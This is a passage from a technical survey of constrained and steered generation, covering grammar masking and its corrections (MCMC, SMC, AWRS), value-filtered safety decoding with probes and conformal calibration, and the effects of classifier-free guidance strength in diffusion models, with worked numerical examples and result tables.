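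The logistic regression ran faster than masking alone, probably because it avoided choices that force the model into long endings. The results on database queries were less consistent. For the one query that combined several tables, masking had a divergence of 0.251, compared with 0.375 and 0.431 for the two versions of SHIM. The parser state leaves out much of the text, so SHIM cannot separate prefixes that share a state but have very different chances of a valid ending. SHIM also needs enough valid examples to learn from, and these would be scarce if the base model wrote only one valid text in 1,000.

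### Reweighting masked drafts

A developer can also correct masked texts without estimating V, because the product of the Zs shows how overrepresented each text is. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues do this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that includes the Metropolis–Hastings sampler tried with GUARD. In their simplest version, the software generates a masked text and then a second one as a possible replacement. If the second has the larger product of Zs, it replaces the first. Otherwise, it replaces the first with a probability equal to its product divided by the first text's product.

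In the example with L and R, suppose the product is 0.01 for every text that begins with L and 0.99 for every text that begins with R. A text that begins with R always replaces one that begins with L, but the reverse happens only about 1 percent of the time. One step cuts the share of texts that begin with L from 50 to 25 percent, and ten steps cut it to 1.04 percent. Each step requires generating another masked draft.

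Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also used MCMC to generate starting inputs for fuzzing, or running a program on many varied inputs to find bugs. The share of a database program's code branches that the inputs reach is a practical measure of their diversity. This share was 28.3 percent when the starting inputs came from masking, 29.9 percent when they came from ASAp, and 33.7 percent when they came from the best version of MCMC after ten steps. That version was the furthest of the three MCMC versions from the filtered distribution, so being closer to that distribution did not always make the inputs more useful.

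Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) corrects the texts before they are finished. The software extends several partial texts at once and multiplies each one's weight by Z at every step. It then resamples them in proportion to their weights, which tends to drop texts likely to reach a dead end and copy more promising ones. With five partial texts, the share of texts beginning with L in the example falls from 50 to about 4 percent. It doesn't reach 1 percent, mainly because in one run out of 32 all five begin with L, so there is nothing better to copy.

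Z normally requires a check of the whole vocabulary. Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS) estimates it from a few draws instead. It draws tokens, removing each one that fails, until one passes, and then continues until a token passes again. The estimate is

(1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first pass) / (1 + total number of rejections).

Suppose one allowed token has probability 0.2 and one forbidden token has probability 0.8. The estimate of the allowed probability is 1 with probability 0.04, 0.5 with probability 0.16 and 0.1 with probability 0.8. It averages exactly 0.2, which is sufficient for sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) because the method only requires estimates that are correct on average.

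Plain SMC reacts only when Z falls, which may be long after the choice that caused the problem. Twisted SMC adds a twist function, a small learned network that predicts how promising each partial text is, and uses these predictions to choose tokens as well as to set the weights. Training the network is difficult when acceptable texts are rare. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, studied a strong tilt toward toxic stories, for which rejection sampling accepts only about one draft in 1,700. They retrained the story model on the sampler's outputs and then retrained the twist function. Two rounds of this lowered the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that proposes texts from 7.97 to 7.02, which still left the two far apart.

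Parys and colleagues compared several methods on two tasks using Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, the model turned questions into SQL database queries, and accuracy is the share of queries that returned the right result. In the second, the model had to write 100 different molecules of a given chemical class.

| Method | Drafts per SQL query | SQL accuracy | Drafts for 100 molecules | Diversity of molecules |
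|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw whole outputs | 2.06 | 57.6% | 793 | 0.83 |
| CARS | 1.11 | 57.8% | 183 | 0.85 |
| Masking | 1.00 | 52.5% | 100 | 0.82 |
| MCMC, 10 steps | 10 | 56.9% | 1,000 | 0.84 |
| SMC with AWRS, 10 partial texts | 10 | 56.7% | 1,000 | 0.83 |

The first two methods sample from the same distribution, so the differences in their accuracy and diversity are due to chance. Masking is about five percentage points less accurate, and CARS avoids this loss using only 11 percent more drafts. The differences in molecular diversity are too small to favor any method.

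### Whether format constraints make answers worse

Several researchers argue that forcing a model into a format lowers the quality of its answers. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that would describe an event with "great" or "huge", but the grammar allows neither word. The model assigns low and similar probabilities to the allowed words, so it selects "real" and continues with "disaster", when the right answer was "major success".

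They then trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to write likely and informative texts within the grammar. This raised scores on translation into sign-language notation, classification and name recognition by an average of 9.8 points. The untrained models used the same grammars, so the gain shows that models can learn to work better within a format, but not how much the format itself lowers quality.

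Lipkin and colleagues compared masked with unconstrained generation, and masking scored better on all five tasks (scores range from 0 to 1).

| Task | Unconstrained | Masking | Redraw (10 drafts) | SMC with AWRS (5 partial texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| JSON documents | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.903 |
| Goals for a planning program | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.528 |
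| Drug-like molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
| Strings that match a pattern | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.990 |

The JSON and pattern tasks test only validity, so a method that enforces validity should do well on them. Masking also helped on the SQL and planning tasks, which require the output to be correct as well as valid.

These results are compatible with the critics' argument because the two sides use different comparisons. Masking improves on unconstrained generation mainly by preventing invalid outputs, which score zero. Filtering also prevents them, and it preserves the base model's relative probabilities for valid outputs. In tests by Lipkin and colleagues and by Parys and colleagues, masking scored three to five percentage points below redrawing on SQL. Much of the harm that critics attribute to formats may therefore come from the distortion masking causes.

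Code generation shows a similar pattern. Melcer and colleagues used a checker to stop the 15-billion-parameter model Starcoder2 from using undefined names in Python. Among the tasks where the choice of method changed any output, the model's first attempt was correct for 21.4 percent without a constraint, 22.1 percent with masking and 25.9 percent with their method.

Most of these experiments used models with at most 15 billion parameters. A mask helps or harms a model less when the model already gives nearly all its probability to allowed tokens. The results therefore may not carry over to the strongest current models, which probably make fewer formatting errors.

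### What a mask can forbid

A mask can enforce any rule that determines which next tokens are allowed, such as the syntax of a language, a schema listing a JSON document's fields, or a ban on particular strings. A fixed context-free grammar cannot require a program to use only names it has already declared, because the allowed names depend on what the model has written so far.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, solve this by updating the grammar during generation. Each new declaration adds a name to those the mask later allows, and a database's schema supplies its column names. In one SQL test where the model could write any name as a column, all 90 queries referred to a column that didn't exist. The updated mask makes this impossible, and on their SQL tasks it raised the share of queries with the right result from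 76 to 100 percent. Generation was 11 to 18 percent slower than with a standard grammar tool. The mask guarantees only that a name exists, so a model can still choose the wrong column.

No comparable list exists for harmful meanings, because a model can express the same advice in many ways. The pharmacy's developer can forbid "two" after "Take", but not every way of telling a customer to double a dose. The ban also blocks harmless sentences such as "Take two minutes to read the leaflet".

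Masking can even make a paraphrase more common. Suppose the base model writes "Take a look at the leaflet" 20 percent of the time, "Take two pills today" 5 percent and "Take both pills today" another 5 percent. Forbidding "two" shifts its probability to the other replies that begin with "Take", so "Take both pills today" rises to 6 percent, and dangerous advice falls only from 10 to 6 percent of replies.

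Banning strings works better when the harm lies in the words themselves. Ahmed and colleagues report that banning a list of toxic expressions, while correcting for the distortion that masking causes, steered a model away from toxic text better than similar methods. To control meaning with a grammar, the pharmacy could allow only replies that a pharmacist has approved. The mask would exclude every unapproved sentence, including dangerous paraphrases, but the bot would lose most of its variety and could still pick an approved reply that is wrong for a particular customer. To keep free-form replies, a developer needs a learned score that estimates what each partial sentence is likely to become, and that estimate can be wrong.

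## Steering each token by predicted safety

The value function V(x), which some methods use to correct grammar masks, can also measure how likely a partial reply x is to end safely if the base model continues it. In the first pharmacy example, 30 percent of all replies begin with "Take", and 25 percent are the harmless leaflet reply, which also begins that way, so V("Take") is 25/30, or about 0.83. V("Take a") is 1 and V("Take two") is 0. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses V to compare tilting and exclusion directly. Its method, value-filtered decoding, forbids every next token whose value is below a cut-off, while the main competing method makes tokens with higher values more likely.

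### Estimating the value of an unfinished reply

Calculating V exactly is impractical, but a developer could estimate it by sampling many continuations of each partial reply and counting the safe ones. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes a safety monitor from Ant Group, notes that labeling training data this way takes a lot of computation.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) steers for properties such as formality and rhyme with less computation. The base model writes complete texts, a checker labels each one, and every prefix gets the label of its full text. A classifier trained on these pairs learns how often texts with a given opening end up with the desired property. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) showed that this training targets the true value function if the base model wrote the training texts.

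Einbinder and colleagues' classifier is a three-layer probe that reads the base model's internal values at the latest token. They trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 replies each, and the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labeled each reply safe or unsafe. Given one safe and one unsafe reply, the probe scores the safe one higher about 95 percent of the time, even from only the first quarter of the text. Its scores are less reliable as probabilities, differing from the actual share of safe endings by 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

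Other methods score partial replies with a reward model trained only on complete ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that such a model can give a partial reply any score. In the extreme case, the score stays at zero until the last token, so it guides none of the earlier ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, found that reward models remain accurate if the text stops at the end of a unit of meaning, which their method detects from the base model's uncertainty about the next token. *TreeBoN* (2024) disputes this for replies longer than 128 tokens. In its tests, scores from the first third of a reply correlated little with the final score, even when the text stopped at such points.

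### Two rules for the next token

Write a(t | x) for the base model's probability of token t after the text x. The soft rule, which Mudgal and colleagues call controlled decoding, gives t a probability proportional to

a(t | x) × exp(λ × V(xt)).

The hard rule keeps a(t | x) if V(xt) is at least c, sets it to zero otherwise, then rescales the remaining probabilities. As with complete outputs, the soft rule gives the distribution closest to the base model for a given average value, and the hard rule gives the closest one that uses only allowed tokens.

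The table applies both rules to three possible next tokens. Its last column multiplies each probability by the value itself, as Yang and Klein do.

| Next token | Value | Base model | Tilt, λ = 2 | Tilt, λ = 10 | Cut-off, c = 0.5 | Multiply by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 60% | 68.9% | 83.1% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| B | 0.90 | 30% | 28.8% | 16.9% | 33.3% | 30.5% |
| C | 0.20 | 10% | 2.4% | 0.005% | 0 | 2.3% |
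| Safe endings if the base model then continues alone | | 88.4% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 94.5% |

The strong tilt nearly eliminates C but also raises the ratio of A's probability to B's from 2 to about 5. The cut-off removes C completely and leaves that ratio unchanged.

Only Yang and Klein's rule produces the filtered distribution, and only if the values are exact and the software applies the rule at every step. Yang and Klein acknowledge that their system cannot fully guarantee the desired property, because it estimates the values and considers only the 200 most likely tokens.

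The soft rule doesn't reproduce a tilt on complete replies either. For a yes/no reward, the exact tilt multiplies the probability of a token with value V by 1 + V × (e^λ − 1), which is the average of exp(λ × reward) over the possible endings of the reply. At λ = 5, a token with a value of 0.5 gets half the weight of a perfectly safe one under the exact tilt, but only a twelfth under the soft rule. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) also distinguishes the average reward from the "free energy" that an exact tilt requires.

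Some systems replace the soft rule with one of two other methods. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) adds a weighted reward to the base model's score for each likely token. Its main version then picks the token with the highest total, so it always gives the same reply to a prompt. This raised the average reward by about 20 percent over choosing the most likely token, but too large a weight made replies less coherent and eventually lowered the reward.

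Li and colleagues' method, CARDS, samples a short segment of text and always accepts it if its reward is above a threshold. Otherwise, it accepts the segment with probability exp((reward − threshold)/β). At β = 0.1, CARDS still accepts a segment whose reward is 0.1 below the threshold 37 percent of the time. Lowering β toward zero turns this soft tilt into a hard cut-off.

### A hard limit on tokens but not on outcomes

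A cut-off of 0.9 still accepts a token after which the base model would end one reply in ten unsafely. The rule therefore excludes some tokens outright but only makes unsafe replies less likely.

With exact values, later steps would block those bad endings. The value of a partial reply is the average of the values of its possible next tokens, so if the reply's value is above the cut-off, at least one next token's value is too. A finished unsafe reply has a value of zero, so the filter would forbid its last token. Once it had an acceptable first token, an exact filter would therefore always have a next token it could allow and would never finish unsafely, for any cut-off above zero. This is stronger than Einbinder and colleagues' corollary, which guarantees only that the chance of a safe ending stays at or above c.

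The cut-off would then control only how early the filter acts. A cut-off barely above zero works like a grammar mask, which allows any token that can still lead to an acceptable ending. A higher cut-off acts sooner but also removes safe replies that begin in a risky way. If 1 percent of the filtered distribution comes from an opening whose value is 0.01, a cut-off of 0.5 removes that entire 1 percent.

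A probe provides no such assurance about endings, because it can give a high score to an unsafe finished reply. In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe a method with a similar gap between theory and practice. It gives each reply a safety budget, deducts from it for unsafe content as the reply grows, and imposes an infinite penalty once the budget is gone. They prove that this ideal version is safe with probability one, but the working version uses a large finite penalty and a learned estimate of future deductions. The working version produced safe replies 91.04 percent of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100 percent with Beaver-7B-v3.

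### Limiting unnecessary interventions

An unnecessary intervention occurs when the filter changes a reply that the base model would have finished safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the share of safe replies affected is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p,

where p is the share of the base model's replies that are safe. (They write the second factor as an average over prompts, which comes to the same number.)

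Suppose the base model writes 1,000 replies, of which 900 are safe, and a filter stops each reply when its value first drops below a cut-off of 0.1. Fewer than one in ten of the stopped replies would have ended safely, so the filter stops at least nine unsafe replies for every safe one. Only 100 replies are unsafe, so the filter can stop at most 11 safe ones, or about 1.2 percent of the 900.

The formal proof uses a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its current value. Among replies that end safely, the current odds of an unsafe ending divided by the odds at the start form a martingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k. The starting odds are 1 to 9 and the odds at the cut-off are 9 to 1, so k is 81, and a reply that would end safely has at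 most a 1 in 81 chance of reaching the cut-off, again about 1.2 percent.

The bound loosens quickly as the cut-off c rises. For the same base model, it is 11 percent at c = 0.5, but at c = 0.9 it reaches 100 percent and so gives no guarantee.

The proof does not hold when the value is estimated. A probe score of 0.1 may not mean a one-in-ten chance of a safe ending, and the expected next score need not equal the current one. A noisy score can also fall below the cut-off by chance at any of the hundreds of tokens in a reply.

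Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit by choosing the cut-off from data. They run the probe on safe replies it was not trained on and record each reply's lowest score. To change at most 5 percent of safe replies, they set the cut-off as high as they can while keeping slightly fewer than 5 percent of those lowest scores below it. This method, a form of conformal calibration, works with any probe, provided that new safe replies resemble the calibration ones. In their tests, the actual rate stayed close to the chosen limit, α. The method limits only the share of safe replies that the filter changes. With a poor probe, the cut-off has to be lower, so more unsafe replies get through.

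### When the cut-off tolerates errors

The hard rule uses the probe only to decide which side of the cut-off each token falls on. In the table's example with c = 0.5, an error of 0.1 in every value doesn't change the next-token distribution. Under the soft rule, errors of up to η can move that distribution by up to tanh(λη/2) in total variation distance. For η = 0.1, that is about 0.10 at λ = 2 and 0.46 at λ = 10.

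The comparison reverses when much of the probability lies near the cut-off. If c is 0.85, an error of 0.1 can make token B fail. This moves a third of the filter's probability, more than three times the limit for the tilt at λ = 2. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' simulations, most tokens had values close to the cut-off, and the errors pushed each value toward the wrong side. As a result, 86 percent of the tokens the filter selected were truly below the cut-off.

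Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, under this kind of error, the filter's tokens have a higher average value than the tilt's if a condition on the two distributions holds. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the theorem sets λ so that the tilt's average estimated value equals c, while the filter requires every token to reach c. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and c is 0.65, then even without errors the filter's tokens average about 0.83 and the tilt's 0.65. Most of the filter's advantage in that simulation therefore comes from the filter being set more strictly than the tilt.

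### Results on harmful requests

Einbinder and colleagues ran their experiments with three small models: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three public datasets that include many harmful requests. They compared the filter with controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS, and gave all four methods the same probe. Their version of CARDS accepts or rejects single tokens instead of segments, so the comparison doesn't test Li and colleagues' original design.

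At each step, the filter draws a token and, if that token fails, draws up to 39 more until one passes. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest score, so the working system isn't strictly an exclusion method. The table shows the results on HH-RLHF, where 84 percent of the base model's replies were harmless.

| Limit on unnecessary interventions (α) | Replies left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Fallback used |
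|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 68.0% |

When the filter was allowed to change at most 5 percent of safe replies, the strictest limit, it did not make replies any safer. It still changed 16.8 percent of all replies, and only about 4 percentage points of that can have been safe ones. The probe must therefore have flagged roughly four out of five of the base model's unsafe replies, but most of the changed versions were unsafe too. Such a strict limit requires a low cut-off, and a replacement token only has to clear that cut-off. Reaching 93.5 percent harmless replies meant allowing changes to 45 percent of safe ones.

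The fall in helpfulness is partly intended, because the judging instructions count a refusal as unhelpful even when the request is harmful. Overall, the filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as competing methods, and sometimes better, though it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The filter's clearest lead was in similarity to the base model's replies, but the measure is biased in its favor. Einbinder and colleagues compared each reply with the one the base model had written to the same prompt. The filter keeps the base model's first draw whenever it passes, so many replies match word for word. Controlled decoding draws 40 candidates and chooses among them at random, which would usually change the text even at λ = 0. It left no reply unchanged, but this is weak evidence of how far its distribution had moved.

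Changing a safe reply can also make it unsafe. When a user asked about making Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered Mistral model declined and discussed the history of the name instead. The filter changed the text partway through the refusal, and the new version went on to describe the device.

To test robustness, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the probe's scores. The table gives the share of replies that were harmless with no added noise and with the most noise, which was twice as large as the score's normal variation.

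| Dataset | Base model | Filter, no noise | Tilt, no noise | Filter, most noise | Tilt, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.905 | 0.945 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.895 | 0.870 |

The filter did better in 14 of 15 settings, three of which had no added noise. Many of the differences are small. On HH-RLHF without noise, the gap of 0.03 is about the size of its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is too large to be due to chance, but the filter ran at α = 85 percent there, which Einbinder and colleagues advise against because it preserves so little of the base model's behavior.

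The tilt ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths they tried elsewhere. They chose the settings to match the two methods' estimated requirements on the value. At this strength, the tilt changes the relative probability of two tokens by at most 22 percent, even if one is certain to end safely and the other unsafely. It barely responds to the probe's scores, so noise in them has little effect. The test shows that a strong filter keeps much of its benefit when the scores are noisy, but it cannot show whether an equally strong tilt would lose more.

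Another weakness is that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labeled the replies used to train the probe and judged the final results, so the kinds of unsafe replies it tends to miss would count as safe both times. The researchers agreed with its safety labels on 256 of 280 replies, or 91.4 percent. The 8.6 percent disagreement rate is nearly as large as the filter's gain on HH-RLHF.

Tests on larger models should now be easier to run. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes ready-made safety probes for 29 open models, including several from the DeepSeek and GLM families. The probes score every token with less than 0.5 percent serving overhead, and Ant Group's researchers have begun using the scores to guide generation as well as monitor it.

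## Guidance strength in diffusion models

Diffusion models also build each output in steps. A developer can steer every step according to what the unfinished image is likely to become, usually with a method called guidance. The strength of the guidance is meant to work like λ in a tilt, but strong guidance changes the images in ways that the tilt formula doesn't predict.

### From noise to image

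To train a diffusion model, developers mix each training image with random noise. If x₀ is the image, written as a list of pixel values, and ε is noise from a normal distribution, the mixture at noise level t is

x_t = √ᾱ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) × ε,

where ᾱ falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). The network learns to predict ε from x_t. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it and repeats, often for 20 to 50 steps.

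The predicted noise also shows which direction leads to likelier images. Zhao and Schwing (2025) explain in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* that the predicted noise equals −√(1 − ᾱ) × ∇log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the distribution of noisy images at noise level t. This gradient is called the score, and subtracting the predicted noise moves the image along it.

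Suppose a user wants a picture of a dog. Classifier guidance adds a second network that estimates p(c | x_t), the probability that the noisy image x_t shows the requested content c. The software then replaces the predicted noise with

ε(x_t) − γ × √(1 − ᾱ) × ∇log p(c | x_t),

where γ is the guidance strength. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the need for a classifier. They trained one network to predict the noise both with and without the label, by leaving the label out at random during training. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions can replace the classifier's gradient, and the formula becomes

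ε(x_t) + γ × (ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)).

At γ = 0 the request has no effect, at γ = 1 the model is an ordinary conditional model, and values above 1 exaggerate the request's effect. (Some papers, including Ho and Salimans', use w = γ − 1.) Both formulas are meant to sample from the distribution p(x) × p(c | x)^γ. This is a tilt of the unconditional model with energy −log p(c | x) and λ = γ.

Negative guidance reverses the sign to steer away from unwanted content u:

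ε(x_t) − s × (ε(x_t, u) − ε(x_t)).

This formula is meant to divide each image's probability by p(u | x)^s. This is an odd way to penalize bad images, because much of the reweighting takes place among harmless ones. At s = 1, an image that certainly shows the unwanted content is penalized only twice as much as one with a 50 percent chance of showing it. But an image with a one-in-a-million chance gains a factor of 1,000 over one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, although both are almost certainly acceptable.

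### The trade between quality and diversity

Ho and Salimans used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, to measure the effect of guidance strength. They used two scores that both rely on an image-recognition network. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the network's internal features for generated and real images. Lower is better, and poor image quality or a lack of variety raises it. The Inception Score rises when the network classifies each image confidently and the images cover many classes. Losing variety within a class barely affects this score, so a model that generates the same clear image every time for a given class can still score well.

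The table gives their results for images of 128 × 128 pixels, with 256 generation steps.

| Strength γ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both scores. Beyond γ = 1.3, individual images keep getting easier to recognize, but the set as a whole looks progressively less like real photographs. At 64 × 64 pixels, FID was best at only γ = 1.1. Strongly guided images also had oversaturated colors. Ho and Salimans warned that losing diversity could do harm where parts of the data are already underrepresented.

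Researchers are still working on the trade-off between realism and variety. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, studied classifier guidance. The classifier often becomes almost certain of the class while the image is still half-formed. Its gradient then vanishes, leaving the rest of the generation practically unguided. They added a penalty that keeps the classifier's predicted probabilities from concentrating on one class too early, and reached an FID of 2.13 on ImageNet at 128 × 128. They tried the penalty with both directions of the KL divergence. The direction that penalizes placing probability on classes where the target distribution has little gave the most realistic images but covered the least of the real data's variety.

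### Tilting and noising in the wrong order

A tilt would cause part of this loss of diversity, but guidance doesn't sample the tilted distribution. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) trace the error to the order of tilting and adding noise. Exact sampling requires the score of the distribution produced by tilting the original image distribution and then adding noise. Guidance adds noise first and then tilts the noisy distribution, which gives the same score only when no noise is left.

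A noisy image could turn into many finished images, and the classifier's probability for it is the average of p(c | x₀) over them. Guidance raises this average to the power γ, but the exact tilt requires the average of p(c | x₀)^γ. The soft rule makes the same kind of error when it steers tokens.

Suppose γ = 4 and every finished image either clearly shows a dog or clearly doesn't. One noisy image has a 90 percent chance of becoming a dog and another has a 50 percent chance. The exact tilt weights them by 0.9 and 0.5, because raising one or zero to the fourth power changes nothing, so the first image should gain a factor of 1.8 over the second. Guidance uses 0.9⁴ and 0.5⁴ instead, which gives a factor of 10.5. It therefore avoids noisy images whose class is still uncertain far more strongly than the exact tilt would. Zhao and Schwing observed this in experiments, where both kinds of guidance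 pushed the developing samples away from the boundary between classes.

At γ = 1 the two averages are identical, so guidance with exact predictions samples from the conditional distribution. For a yes/no condition, this is the filtered distribution. The error appears only when a developer raises γ above 1.

### An example on the number line

Suppose each image is represented by a single number x, which the base model draws from a standard normal distribution, which has variance 1. The developer wants to avoid values beyond ±2, which make up 4.6 percent of the output.

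Take the energy x²/2 and λ = 3. The normal density is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so the tilted density is proportional to

exp(−x²/2) × exp(−3x²/2) = exp(−2x²),

which is a normal distribution with variance 0.25. Its standard deviation is 0.5, so ±2 lies four standard deviations from the center, and about 6 samples in 100,000 fall beyond it. Cutting the original distribution off at ±2 leaves none there and keeps a variance of about 0.77.

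Now suppose a diffusion model has to produce the tilt through guidance. If a classifier approves x with probability exp(−x²/2), guidance at γ = 3 is meant to produce the same tilted distribution. We can solve this case exactly for a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise at each step. When half the variance is signal, the tilt requires an extra pull toward zero of 0.6x, but guidance applies 1.0x. These excesses add up over the steps, and the samples end with a variance of 2^(−γ) instead of the tilt's 1/(1 + γ).

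| Method | Variance | Share beyond ±2 | KL divergence from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 4.6% | 0 |
| Exact tilt, λ = 3 | 0.25 | 6 in 100,000 | 0.32 |
| Guided sampler, γ = 3 | 0.125 | 15 in a billion | 0.60 |
| Cut off at ±2 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.05 |

Guidance makes extreme values much rarer than the tilt does, but its samples have half the tilt's variance. This error grows quickly with guidance strength. At γ = 7, the tilt's variance is 1/8 and the guided sampler's is 1/128. The cut-off changes the distribution least, for the same reason as in the pharmacy example with graded energies.

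### Where guided samples end up

Chidambaram and colleagues proved that guidance can deviate far from the tilted distribution in two other simple cases. In the first, the data form two classes on separate intervals of the number line, one positive and one negative. Every point in the positive interval belongs to its class with certainty, so the tilted distribution is the same at every positive strength. Guided samples nevertheless drift toward the end of the interval farthest from the other class, and as γ grows, nearly all of them end up close to that edge.

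In the second case, the classes are normal distributions centered on 1 and −1, so there is no edge to stop the drift. Once the strength γ is large enough, nearly all guided samples lie above √(γ − 1). At γ = 101 that threshold would be 10, while the density of the tilted distribution peaks at about 2.5.

These results assume perfect predictions. Chidambaram and colleagues construct cases where even a small error in the predicted scores causes strong guidance to take samples outside the data. Under strong guidance, the developing sample swings past the edge of the data before returning. While outside, it passes through regions where the network has had little training, and an error there can stop it from coming back. This may explain the distorted images users see at high strengths. The paper's rule of thumb is to use the largest strength at which samples don't swing out and return.

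Real image models can produce many kinds of image for a single prompt. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study which kinds survive guidance. They model the images for one prompt as several clusters and the unconditional model's output as a single broad cloud. They chose a single cloud because unconditional models produce noticeably worse images in practice, so a rough shape seems to describe what those models have learned fairly well.

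They derive the guided distribution exactly and find two effects. Guidance moves each cluster γ times as far from the center of the cloud, which exaggerates the cluster's typical features. It also makes the samples crowd toward one image, the one the model would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero, because generation starts from ordinary noise. If the starting noise had γ times the usual variance, guidance would instead spread each cluster out.

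Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, on FLUX.2-klein-base-9B and on models they trained on ImageNet. For FLUX, they looked for prompts that gave two kinds of picture about equally often at γ = 1, such as an animal facing left or right. They generated 512 images per prompt at each strength from 1 to 12 and used a vision-language model to sort them. As the theory predicts, the kind that matched the zero-noise image became more common at higher strengths, but the other kind didn't disappear. The main results show the five prompts with the largest increases, so they are better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its usual size.

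The limit on collapse also assumes that each cluster is as wide as the unconditional cloud, an assumption Pfrommer and colleagues call unrealistic. In the number-line example, the condition narrows the distribution, and the variance halves with each unit of strength, approaching zero. A request that greatly narrows the range of images may therefore lose more variety than their formula suggests. Guidance can collapse an image model's output without changing its weights, whereas mode collapse in language models has other causes, mainly in training.

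### Spreading guidance over the steps

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the guided distribution for any data, again for a deterministic sampler with exact scores. It is the intended tilt multiplied by

exp( −½ γ(γ − 1) × ∫ g² × ‖difference between the two scores‖² dt ),

where g sets the amount of noise at each moment and the integral follows the path from the finished sample back to its starting noise. Samples whose paths pass through regions where the conditional and unconditional scores disagree strongly become rarer than the tilt would make them.

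Jiang and Ma checked the formula on ten points around a circle. The condition doubled the weight of four neighboring points, so the exact tilt would keep those four equally common at every strength. Instead, the least common of the four appeared 67 percent as often as the most common at γ = 3, and 10 percent as often at γ = 9. The formula predicted the distribution of samples across the points to within about 2 percent in total variation distance.

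In a standard noise schedule, the factor g² in the integral is about 200 times larger at the noisy end than at the clean end, so guidance of constant strength has most of its effect while the model is determining the layout and colors. One possible remedy is Jiang and Ma's schedule, which concentrates guidance at intermediate noise levels. On the circle at γ = 9, a version of this schedule made the least common point 81 percent as common as the most common one, up from 10 percent.

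The gains on real models are smaller. The next table compares constant guidance with the schedule on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Vendi score measures diversity as roughly the number of distinct images among 16 made from one prompt. Real photographs have a color saturation of 0.33.

| Average γ | FID, constant | FID, schedule | Vendi, constant | Vendi, schedule | Saturation, constant | Saturation, schedule |
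|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 6.54 | 6.81 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 67.7 | 67.9 | 5.40 | 5.71 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 71.6 | 70.6 | 5.27 | 5.22 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 23 | 82.3 | 74.5 | 5.67 | 5.24 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

These FIDs come from only 1,000 images and 8 generation steps, so they aren't comparable with Ho and Salimans' figures. At γ = 7, the schedule gives about 6 percent more diversity at nearly the same FID. It helps most clearly at very high strengths, where it prevents most of the damage to colors and image quality. The Vendi score for constant guidance rises again at γ = 23, but Jiang and Ma attribute such increases to artifacts, which make images differ without adding useful variety.

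### Hard limits on continuous outputs

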